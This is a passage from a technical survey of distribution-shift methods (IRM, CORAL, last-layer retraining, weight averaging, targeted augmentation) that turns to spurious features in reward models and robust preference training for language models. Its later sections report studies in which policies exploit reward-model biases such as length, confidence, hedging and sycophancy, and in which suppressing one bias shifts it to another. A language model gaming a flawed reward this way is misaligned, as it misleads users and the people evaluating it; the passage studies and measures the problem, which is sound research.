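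CausIRL and MMD-AAE, like CORAL, penalize differences in the features' distribution. Lynch and colleagues chose hyperparameters using only data from the training environments, so CORAL's lead of more than 7 points over ERM didn't depend on tuning on test data. This selection method worked because a model that recognizes the breed itself also does very well in training. In Colored MNIST, the stable feature is less accurate than the shortcut in the training domains, so validation on those domains favors models that use the shortcut.

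IRM was the worst method with the smaller network and less than two points better than ERM with the larger one. Lynch and colleagues take this as support for the theoretical warnings about IRM. The design of the data offers a more specific explanation. In the one-to-one version, a breed's own background identifies that breed with certainty in both training environments, and the shared background gives no information about the breed in either. Only the frequency of the backgrounds changes, so the probability of each breed given the background is the same in both. The background is therefore an invariant feature by IRM's definition, and exact IRM's constraint would not rule it out. The many-to-many version has a similar flaw, because each pair of backgrounds goes with the same pair of breeds throughout training.

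CORAL instead compares the distribution of features, which does differ between the environments for a feature that detects the shared background, since that background appears in 3% of pictures in one and 13% in the other. This may be why CORAL beat ERM on all three one-to-one sets, by 4 to 12 points with the larger network. But it can't fully explain CORAL's results, because CORAL also gained 12 points on a many-to-many set in which every background is equally common in both environments. MMD-AAE beat ERM by almost 9 points with one network and matched it with the other, so we shouldn't expect any of these rankings to hold for every model.

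### How much of the negative record survives

The objection that the datasets lack shortcuts is strong against DomainBed's averages, most of which come from datasets like PACS. Those averages don't measure whether ERM resists spurious features, and Spawrious shows that it often doesn't. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* quotes Salaudeen criticizing the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment, and nothing in the comparisons justifies that assumption.

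The objection doesn't apply to the results on Colored MNIST or on the hospital records with a planted column. Both contain a shortcut that reverses in the test, and the shortcut's strength varies between the training environments, as IRM requires. IRM still failed on both when the researchers selected models using only the training environments. These failures are the strongest evidence against IRM because they occurred under the conditions it was designed for. Spawrious is weaker evidence because its training environments don't expose the shortcut in the way IRM requires.

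The natural datasets are useful for choosing a method in practice, even if they are poor tests of the theory. Someone with data from several hospitals and no particular suspicion about what might change has little reason to prefer IRM or group DRO to ERM. CORAL is reasonable to try, but its results on WILDS are a reason to check it before adopting it. Someone who can identify the likely shortcut, however, can collect a validation set in which it fails. In the hospital experiment, using such a set improved ERM more than any change of algorithm did.

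## What ordinary training already learns and what improves on it

ERM does well on natural datasets partly because of how people labelled them. In most image benchmarks, annotators looked at the same pictures the model receives, so the relation between picture and label hardly changes across environments. ERM networks also tend to learn the stable features even when their predictions rely on spurious ones. The changes that have most improved OOD accuracy build on these learned features, and few replace the average loss with an invariant or worst-case objective.

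### When people supply the labels

When annotators nearly always agree, the picture almost determines the label, whether it was taken at a beach or in a pasture. The two students in the IRM paper's closing conversation use this to argue that IRM and ERM can share a solution. If the network can represent a predictor that makes no errors in any environment, that predictor's output determines the label in all of them, so it satisfies IRM's constraint. Its average error is also zero, so it minimizes ERM's objective.

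Colored MNIST is designed to break this condition by having 25% of its labels flipped. Without the flips, shape would determine the label, while color would still match it only 85% of the time in training, so the rule with the lowest error would use shape alone. Datasets such as PACS have no deliberate flips, which may help explain why ERM does well on them.

The argument has a gap, because zero error in the training environments doesn't guarantee zero error in new ones. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, a grass detector also makes no training errors. The students therefore warn that ERM would need data from many environments. They also discuss models that are too simple for the task. If Y = X² and X has a mean of zero, the only invariant linear rule always predicts zero, even though X is the sole cause of Y. In such cases they would use validation data to lower the invariance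 penalty and fall back on ERM.

### Good features with bad weights

The last layer of a neural classifier gives each class a score, which is a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers compute. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that on the Waterbirds dataset this score is roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. Suppose a waterbird adds 2 points to the "waterbird" score and a land background subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network predicts "landbird" even though its features encode the bird correctly. A small enough weight on the background would correct the error.

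To test whether the features really are that good, they trained networks with ERM on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird to different degrees. They then tested each network on ordinary pictures and on the same kinds of birds against plain gray. Worst-group accuracies were as follows:

| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on plain gray |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
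| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Plain gray only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background did very badly on such pictures, but it recognized birds on gray backgrounds almost as well as a network trained only on gray-background pictures. All four networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, so some of the bird features may have come from pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results on other datasets without pretraining.

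Their method, deep feature reweighting, replaces only the last layer:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary training data. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take held-out data with group labels and subsample the groups to equal size.
4. Train a new last layer on this balanced set by logistic regression, with a penalty that lets it drop irrelevant features.

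They repeat the last two steps with ten random subsets and average the resulting weights. The strength of the penalty is the only hyperparameter to tune. These were the results, with group DRO for comparison:

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, last layer retrained | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
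| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Retraining one layer roughly matches group DRO, which needs group labels for the entire training set. The comparison with ERM exaggerates the gains, because these ERM models were not tuned for worst-group accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues tuned ERM with group labels and reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. Retraining one layer still does better, by 7 points on Waterbirds and 9 on CelebA.

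*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) applies the same procedure to networks trained with group DRO. The results were similar to those for ERM networks, so group DRO's advantage seems to come mostly from better last-layer weights rather than better features.

Retraining the last layer can't correct every bias. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, and an ordinary one classified by shape in only 21% of such pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34% by retraining the last layer on images with altered textures, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 11 points. A network trained entirely on the altered images classified by shape 81% of the time.

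### What the held-out data contribute

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) concludes that one reported benefit of last-layer retraining is mostly illusory. Earlier work had found that retraining helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. That would matter because the method could then be used without knowing the groups.

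They varied the ratio of small groups to large ones from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training data and the held-out data, keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data, and it did worse when the held-out data was less balanced. On the standard datasets, without any balancing, retraining either lowered worst-group accuracy or made no clear difference.

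Methods that appear to work without group labels balance the groups indirectly. One of them, automatic feature reweighting, weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the ERM model gave to the correct class. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one from the same class with p = 0.9. Since ERM does worst on small groups, these weights favor them. Balancing the classes can have a similar effect. On CelebA, some ways of balancing the classes work badly when applied to the whole network, but retraining the last layer on class-balanced data matched the accuracy of the best balancing method.

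The information about which feature to distrust therefore comes from the held-out data. Using that information to retrain the last layer takes little compute, but someone still has to supply it or find a proxy for it.

### ERM features in unseen domains

Waterbirds tests a change in the mix of known groups. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, who had analyzed IRM's failures in 2020, asked in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022) whether ERM's features are also good enough for a new domain. They trained networks with ERM on the training domains of several DomainBed datasets and froze the features. They then deliberately cheated by training a new last layer on labelled data from all the domains, including the test domain, and measured accuracy on other examples from the test domain.

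This raised accuracy by roughly 10 to 15% over the best methods of the time. Accuracy was usually close to that of a network trained from start to finish with the same illicit data, though it was about 5% lower in a few domains. The method did not work well on pretrained features that had not gone through ERM training on the task, so the huge number of features alone doesn't explain the result.

The experiment shows that a good last layer exists, but not how to find it without test data. Rosenfeld and colleagues propose rescaling the frozen features in each domain to have zero mean, equal variances and no correlations, then training one linear classifier on all domains together. The classifier must give every class the same probability at each domain's mean, so that a shift in the mean has no effect. This method matched or beat earlier ones. Several of the earlier methods did much better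 on frozen features than when training whole networks, and often beat ERM. Part of their poor record may therefore come from the difficulty of optimizing a complicated objective over an entire deep network.

### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging has raised accuracy on DomainBed more reliably than invariance penalties. A network's weights keep moving during training, and the final ones depend partly on chance. SWAD, a method from Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, replaces them with an average over many steps:

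final weights = average of the weights at steps t_s, t_s + 1, …, t_e

SWAD starts averaging weights at t_s, the first step after which the validation loss stops improving for a set number of steps. It stops at t_e, when that loss has stayed above a tolerance for a while, which suggests overfitting. The validation data come from the training domains, so SWAD uses no data from the test domain.

The idea is that ERM often stops at the edge of a flat region, where small changes in the weights barely affect the training loss, and that the average lies nearer the middle. Cha and colleagues support this with a bound:

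test error < worst training loss within distance γ of the weights + half the average divergence between the training domains and the test domain + a term that shrinks with more data

A flat region makes the first term small, but averaging does not reduce the divergence, which can be large. The proof also assumes that the correct label for a given input is the same in every domain.

SWAD averaged 66.9% accuracy on five DomainBed datasets, compared with 63.3% for ERM in the DomainBed study and 64.2% in a later run. Mixup and CutMix, which blend or splice training images to improve ordinary accuracy, did not help in unseen domains.

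*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) averages the weights of independently trained models and improved on the best DomainBed results of its time. The result is a single network, so prediction takes no more compute than with one of the original models. The paper's analysis links variance between models to shifts in which the inputs look unfamiliar, and bias to shifts in which correlations change. Averaging mainly reduces variance, so it should help more with unfamiliar inputs such as sketches and paintings than with a shortcut that all the models have learned.

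### More pretraining data

Most networks in these comparisons start from weights pretrained on a larger dataset. *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models* (2022) compares several starting points on the same five datasets. It also introduces MIRO, a penalty that discourages the network from losing information contained in its pretrained features. The average accuracies were:

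| Method | ResNet-50, pretrained on 1.3 million images | RegNet, pretrained on 3.6 billion images |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 60.7% | |
| IRM | 61.6% | |
| ERM | 64.2% | 68.0% |
| CORAL | 64.5% | |
| MIRO | 65.9% | 74.1% |
| ERM with SWAD | 66.9% | 73.2% |
| MIRO with SWAD | 68.1% | 77.3% |

The RegNet is also a larger network, so the improvement can't all be attributed to more data. Even so, the gap between the two columns is several times larger than the gap between ERM and CORAL. SWAD also improves the larger model more, by 5.2 points compared with 2.7.

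A better pretrained model doesn't always give a better result. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, but one version of it reached only 61.1% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, less than the ImageNet network. The same model reached 73.7% with MIRO, so ordinary fine-tuning apparently destroyed features that would have been useful in the unseen domain.

### Does pretraining only make the test familiar?

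A model pretrained on much of the web has probably seen many sketches and paintings, so a test on sketches may no longer be a test on an unseen domain. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured how much this matters. They labelled thousands of web images by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from drawings, paintings and similar renditions, and used it to extract 57 million photographs from a web dataset. They then trained CLIP from scratch on these photographs and on other sets of the same size:

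| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web dataset | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, its accuracy on most rendition test sets was around 40% of that of a model trained on an equally large random sample. This was true with both 4 million and 57 million training images, so more photographs did not close the gap. However, a model trained on more photographs later needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

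Training on diverse domains seems to help even when the test domain isn't one of them. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) compares CLIP models trained mostly on natural images with models trained on a diverse set of domains that excluded the test domain. The models trained on diverse domains did better on the test domain. Some of the benefit of pretraining therefore comes from generalizing to unseen domains, although seeing the test domain during training appears to matter a great deal.

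Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, looked at individual test images. The presence of a similar picture in the pretraining data predicted only weakly whether a fine-tuned model would classify an image correctly. A much better predictor was how closely the original CLIP model matched the image to the text of its label. They used this match to split the five datasets, after removing very low scores, which often meant wrong labels, and very high ones, where the label often appeared as text in the picture. All the methods below started from the same CLIP model:

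| Method | All images | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| SWAD | 72.2% | 78.6% | 51.1% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 77.7% | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones and uses CLIP's text encoder during training. In a comparison by Teterwak and colleagues, fine-tuning CLIP with ERM gave worse results than not fine-tuning it. They used the recommended settings for each method, but those for ERM were chosen for smaller networks, so better tuning might close part of the gap.

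They conclude that current methods mostly exploit what pretraining has already learned. The match score partly builds in this conclusion, because CLIP classifies images by the same kind of score, and an image it matches poorly may simply be hard. The last row is a better guide because it shows what a model could achieve on the same images with data from the test domain. MIRO with weight averaging fell 7 points short of it on well-matched images and 19 points short on poorly matched ones. Much of the shortfall comes from the camera-trap pictures of Terra Incognita, and without them the gaps shrink to about 1 and 9 points. The best methods also beat ERM by 10 points on the poorly matched images, so they do more than preserve CLIP's successes on easy images.

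### Removing a known nuisance

A designer who knows which feature is misleading can sometimes randomize it in the training data and then use ERM as usual. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, tested this on three tasks:

- For tumor detection, they randomly varied the color of the tissue stain, which differs between hospitals.
- For animals in camera-trap images, they cut out each animal and pasted it onto another background, using only cameras that had also recorded the same species.
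- For bird calls, they pasted each call into other recordings from the same region and varied the recording level.

The restrictions on where to paste matter because a background shows the habitat as well as irrelevant details such as the number of trees. African elephants don't live in Guatemalan forests, for example, and when an animal is blurred or half hidden, the habitat may be the best evidence available. Augmentation that randomizes everything that varies between domains would remove this evidence. Generic changes such as flipping the image leave the misleading details in place.

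Targeted augmentation scored 90.5% on tumors, compared with 75.3% for the best generic or invariance-based alternative. The corresponding scores were 36.5% and 33.3% on camera traps, and 37.8% and 31.8% on bird calls. The tumor result stands out because neither IRM nor CORAL had improved on ERM in an early comparison on that dataset.

Gao and colleagues explain the gain with a linear model in which the training domains are a random sample of all domains. With few training domains, irrelevant details correlate with the label by chance, and adding examples from the same domains doesn't remove the correlation. The tumor training data come from only three hospitals. Randomizing the stain removes its chance correlation with the label, so the model needs fewer hospitals to learn a rule that transfers to new ones.

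This requires knowing the nuisance and being able to change it without damaging the rest of the input. Stain color is easy to alter, but cutting out animals requires an outline of each one. Nobody has an equally simple edit for most differences between two hospitals' patient records.

### The preference for simple features

All of these improvements work better if the network has learned the stable features. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed that a network may not learn them. They stacked small images vertically in pairs, with a handwritten 0 and a car in one class and a handwritten 1 and a truck in the other. Either image alone was enough to identify the class, but the digits are much easier to tell apart than the vehicles.

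Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit. Shuffling the digits among the test images reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling the vehicles hardly changed their outputs. One of these networks reached 95.4% when it trained on the vehicles alone, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

In an experiment with artificial data, one feature separated the classes with a single threshold but predicted the label only 95% of the time. Each of the other features predicted the label perfectly, but the two classes alternated in seven bands along it. Simple networks relied entirely on the less accurate feature and reached about 95% accuracy on test data. When the researchers removed that feature, the networks reached 100%. A bias toward simple features can therefore outweigh the accuracy advantage that the stable feature should have when people label consistently.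 Ensembles of independently trained networks had the same problem, which is one reason to train several models that disagree.

This can fit with the evidence that ERM features are good, because the features ERM learns depend partly on how often the digit agrees with the class. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the joined-image experiment at different levels of agreement, then trained a new last layer on balanced data to test whether the features could be used to classify the other half of the image. When the digit agreed with the class in 99% or 95% of the training images, the new layer was nearly as accurate as a network trained on the other half alone. When the digit always agreed, the other half could still be classified if it showed digits or clothing, but not reliably if it showed cars and trucks.

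A few exceptions in the training data can therefore be enough for the network to learn the harder feature, even if its predictions still follow the easy one. But exceptions are not always enough. In the seven-band experiment, about 5% of the training examples contradicted the simple feature. The networks fitted most of these exceptions, presumably by memorizing them, without learning the features that would have worked on new data.

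Large pretrained models have seen far more exceptions, but the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 mentioned at the start still relied on shortcuts such as an object's usual background. Context can also make a visible object harder to recognize. Teterwak and colleagues found that the images CLIP matched poorly to their labels included cars in front of historical buildings and beds in rooms full of children's decorations. In most of the datasets, the match was worse when the labelled object was smaller.

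## Invariant and robust training of language models and reward models

Developers often fine-tune a language model on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. In the usual Bradley-Terry form, the difference between the scores gives a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which equals 50% when the scores are the same. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers score highly.

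A reward model trained this way is fitted by ERM on pairs of answers, so it can pick up spurious features like any other classifier. Longer answers often contain more information and confident ones are more often right, so length and confidence both correlate with human preferences. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) points out that a limited set of comparisons can't distinguish the true reward from wrong alternatives that fit equally well. Besides length, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words copied from the question as spurious features. Sycophancy, or agreement with the user's opinions, is another common example.

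Unlike an image classifier, a reward model is subject to a distribution shift caused by its own scores. Policy training normally includes a penalty, with weight β, that keeps the policy close to the original model. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β), up to rescaling. Suppose two equally good answers start out equally likely, and the reward model scores the longer one 0.2 higher, which corresponds to a predicted chance of only 55% that people prefer it. With β = 0.05, the longer answer becomes about 55 times as likely as the shorter one. A bias too small to matter much in a test of the reward model can therefore dominate what the policy writes.

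### Measuring the reliance

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a standard test of whether reward models rank the better answer first. For school mathematics problems, it paired an incorrect answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). A model without a length bias should choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were less accurate when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

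Hedging also had a large effect. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored wrong answers higher when stated directly than when hedged.

As a remedy, Fein and colleagues computed the average difference between the model's activations on, for example, long and short answers, and removed that direction from the activations before scoring. If the score is a weighted sum of the activations, this is equivalent to editing the last layer's weights, much like the last-layer retraining that works on Waterbirds. The method reduced the biases for length, hedging and answer position without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. Sycophancy and a preference for the writing style of particular language models were harder to remove.

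### Equalizing returns across groups

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, brought the V-REx penalty to preference training. Their policy solves

maximize average return − β_v · Var(return in group 1, …, return in group m)

where the return is the total reward for an answer. The method needs no group labels. A classifier divides the answers into groups, usually two, so as to make the variance as large as possible, and the policy then tries to reduce it. In practice this separates easy prompts from hard ones. A second component relaxes the penalty for leaving the original model on the hard group, which gives the policy more room to explore there.

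They trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on dialogue and summarization. The baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with the usual fixed penalty. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged each version's answer better than the baseline's, minus how often it judged it worse, in percentage points:

| Version | Harmful prompts | Helpful prompts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
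| Full method | +14.5 | +22.8 | +16.4 |
| Variance penalty only | +6.7 | +15.4 | +8.4 |
| Relaxed penalty on hard prompts only | +1.0 | +3.9 | +4.9 |
| Group DRO with inferred groups | +9.3 | +7.3 | +3.1 |
| JTT with inferred groups | +12.0 | +12.8 | +4.7 |
| Full method, variance penalty 100 times as strong | −9.5 | +10.4 | −9.6 |

Human judges favored the full method by similar margins. It uses no extra preference data, so the gain comes from the objective, mostly from the variance penalty. It is less clear whether penalizing variance works better than optimizing for the worst group, because the variance penalty alone did worse than group DRO and JTT on harmful prompts.

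Its strength was again hard to set. Zheng and colleagues tried four values, and the smallest did best on all three tasks. At five or ten times that value, the lead on summaries almost disappeared. The main results use the value that did best in these same comparisons, and a similar search over PPO's own penalty might have narrowed the gap. The full method matched DPO, a simpler method that needs no reinforcement learning, on harmful prompts and beat it on the other two tasks.

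None of this shows that the policy stopped exploiting spurious features. The reward model stays the same, and if a policy earns the same bonus for length in both groups, there is no variance to penalize. There is better evidence that the method makes training steadier. The return under PPO rose and then fell, while the new method's return rose and then levelled off. The benefit also carried over to news articles after training on Reddit posts. The method lost to PPO without the usual penalty in 12.8% of cases on news articles, compared with 32.2% on Reddit posts.

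### Worst-group preference optimization

Annotators also disagree with one another, and training on the average comparison favors the majority. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply group DRO to this problem. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the policy π on the comparisons directly. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, its loss is

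−log σ( β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)] )

where π₀ is the original model. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with β log(π/π₀) in the role of the reward. The robust version minimizes the average loss of the worst group. As in the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, groups with high losses gain weight exponentially. Every comparison needs a group label, which the prompt also includes, so the policy can give different groups different answers.

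Ramesh and colleagues ran a test on real opinions, using survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. The most popular option in a country counted as the preferred answer, and another option, chosen at random, as the rejected one. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B with IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, and with its worst-group version. Over five runs, the worst-group version had a lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst country than ordinary IPO, and a smaller gap between countries.

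Both versions trained on the same comparisons, so the objective explains this difference. But the survey experiment has no baseline that simply balances the groups, an approach that performs about as well as group DRO on most image and text datasets. Ramesh and colleagues did include this baseline in simulations with 300 comparisons. The worst-group method beat it by a relatively small margin when the groups differed only in size, and by a larger margin when one group's preferences were also harder to learn, a problem that balancing by size can't correct. The researchers acknowledge that the method offers no significant advantage when groups are equally large and equally difficult.

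Worst-group training over countries doesn't address length bias, because if people in all five countries tend to choose longer answers, every mixture of their data shows the same tendency. Similarly, DRO over the training environments of Colored MNIST doesn't remove color.

Other versions of DPO replace the labelled groups with a ball of distributions around the training data. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) compares two of them with plain DPO on held-out comparisons:

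| Method | Win rate, 1-billion-parameter Llama | Win rate, 8-billion-parameter Llama |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% (±1.6) | 72.9% (±1.4) |
| DPO with a Wasserstein ball | 73.5% (±1.6) | 74.2% (±1.5) |
| DPO with a Kullback-Leibler ball | 74.1% (±1.5) | 75.4% (±1.4) |

The gains are 1.3 to 2.5 points, not much larger than the stated uncertainty. Hu and colleagues' work on classification would suggest small gains, since choosing the better of two answers is a classification task. The paper that reports these gains also reports larger ones from robust versions of REBEL, another preference-training algorithm.

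Researchers disagree about what the set of distributions should contain. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that developers control the prompts and answers fairly well, so robustness should target noise in the preference labels, which more data is unlikely to remove. *TPO* (2026) instead combines shifts in groups, prompts and preferences, and finds no earlier method that covers all three.

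### Counterfactual preference data

A more direct approach is to show the reward model what should and shouldn't change its score. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, assume that an answer has causal attributes, such as factual accuracy and relevance, which determine its quality. Everything else about it, such as length or formatting, is spurious. Earlier causal work by Wang and others penalized a reward model's dependence on spurious factors that the designer had to list in advance. The method of Srivastava and colleagues, Crome, needs only the causal attributes, and a language model lists those. It adds two kinds of training pair:

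- **Upgrades and downgrades.** A language model rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one causal attribute, and the better version gets the preference label.
- **Ties.** Two answers appear under an unrelated question. Neither is relevant any more, so the label is a tie.

For example, two explanations of photosynthesis might appear under a question about tax law. If the reward model still scores the longer one higher, it pays a penalty. The loss for a tie is

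−½ [ log σ(r(A) − r(B)) + log σ(r(B) − r(A)) ]

which is lowest when the scores are equal. Preference pairs, both original and rewritten, keep the ordinary loss. The ties are meant to deal with a weakness of the rewritten pairs, since making an explanation clearer may also make it longer.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome on RewardBench with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to other questions. They tested three base models, each with two reward model setups. Crome had the highest average score in all six cases, beating RRM by 1.1 to 5.5 points and the ordinary model by 5 to 17. The gains were largest on safety and reasoning, but Crome did worse than RRM on the difficult chat questions in three of the six cases.

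Most of this improvement must come from the added data, because the objective is ordinary preference learning plus a loss for ties. It is harder to tell whether the data helps because of its causal design or because the reward model is learning from the judgement of a stronger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote the new pairs. Neither baseline in the main comparison received those pairs. When Gemma-3-27B, a weaker model, wrote them instead, Crome's lead over RRM in the same setup fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the causal method is responsible for the improvement, but the drop shows that the quality of the model writing the pairs matters too. Their comparison of different types of pairs is better evidence for the design, because every version with ties, which teach the model what to ignore, beat the version with only upgrades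 and downgrades.

Crome also did better than the ordinary reward model in best-of-N selection, where the reward model picks the highest-scoring of N answers. With N = 32, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary model's in 21.9%. Crome's choices were also more often correct on school mathematics problems, where the result doesn't depend on a judge's preferences.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from the idea that a good answer reveals what the question was. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer, and use the reconstruction error s to adjust the training of the reward model:

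−log σ( r(w) − r(l) + k[s(w) − s(l)] )

Training on the same preferences with this loss shifts the reward by −ks, so an answer that fits the prompt poorly gets a lower reward. The accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter model on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%.

This method also depends on extra data. The decoder trains on 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them from much larger language models. It picked an original answer over a restyled version 87.7% of the time, more often than a decoder trained on 80,000 prompts with one answer each. This suggests that having several answers to the same prompt matters more than the total number of answers, though the two sets of answers also came from different sources. On its own, the decoder could not distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. It also rates refusals as off-topic, even when refusing is right, so Lu and colleagues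 switch the adjustment off when the preferred answer's error is much higher than the rejected one's.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) is closer to causal representation learning. Its method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal representation into causal and non-causal factors. When some of the test answers were given a sycophantic opening, an ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy on familiar data and 5.8 on unfamiliar data, and CausalRM lost much less. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues implies that such a split can't be learned from unlabelled data alone, so its success depends on the assumptions and training signals that define the two kinds of factors.

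### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) report the most serious negative result in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a leading reward model and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and the model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty was the cause. The result held over four random seeds.

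A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that length and confidence are jointly normal across the original model's answers, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of −0.5 because long answers contain more caveats. The reward model gives one point per unit of each. With β = 1, the best policy raises average length and average confidence by 0.5 each. If we delete the length term from the reward, average length falls to 0.5 below its original level, but average confidence rises to 1 above its original level because the reward no longer favors long answers, which tend to be less confident.

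A test on the original answers would miss this, because on those answers the edited reward no longer depends on length and depends on confidence exactly as before. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true reward. To tell these outcomes apart, a tester must measure several features at once in answers from a policy optimized against the edited reward.

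A review of 30 published attempts to remove biases from preference learning found that none reported enough evidence to establish success, though some may have succeeded. A higher RewardBench score, the main evidence for many such methods, isn't enough. Crome's best-of-N results come closer to the required test because the reward model selects the answers, but a win rate doesn't show whether those answers became more confident or more sycophantic.

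### Choosing pretraining data

Group DRO can also set the proportions of web pages, books, code and other sources in a language model's pretraining data, a use that *DoReMi* (2023) introduced. *CausalMix* (2026) describes DoReMi's two main steps. A small proxy model trains with group DRO over the sources, and a full-sized model then trains on data resampled in the resulting proportions. Because the full-sized model uses the ordinary loss, DoReMi puts into practice Słowik and Bottou's conclusion that DRO amounts to ERM on a well-chosen mixture.

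According to *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026), the proxy gives more weight to sources with a high excess loss, which is the proxy's loss minus that of a reference model. It doesn't target the source with the highest loss because some text is hard to predict. The final proportions are the weights averaged over the proxy's training.

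*DoReMi* compares the result with the default proportions on 22 sources. In these runs the proxy was as large as the final model, and the loss is log-perplexity, for which lower is better:

| Parameters | Worst source, default | Worst source, DoReMi | Average, default | Average, DoReMi | Sources improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | 2.39 | 2.19 | 2.32 | 2.13 | 22 of 22 |
| 510 million | 2.14 | 2.14 | 2.08 | 2.06 | 15 of 22 |
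| 760 million | 2.05 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 1.94 | 17 of 22 |
| 1 billion | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.87 | 1.83 | 19 of 22 |

The improvement is large only for the smallest model. DoReMi also raised accuracy on downstream tasks, but the default proportions are a weak baseline if nobody chose them carefully.

Later comparisons only partly supported the idea. *Aioli* (2024) compared several mixing methods, including DoReMi, with stratified sampling, which takes an equal amount from each source. The existing methods did worse than stratified sampling on at least one dataset. *Aioli* attributes their performance largely to how accurately each one estimates the effect on the loss of changing the proportions. *DUET* (2025) found that DoReMi's fairly even mixture did worse than one chosen with feedback from the task of interest. The comparison is unequal because DoReMi has no access to the task, but a developer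 who knows the task has little reason to prepare for the worst source.

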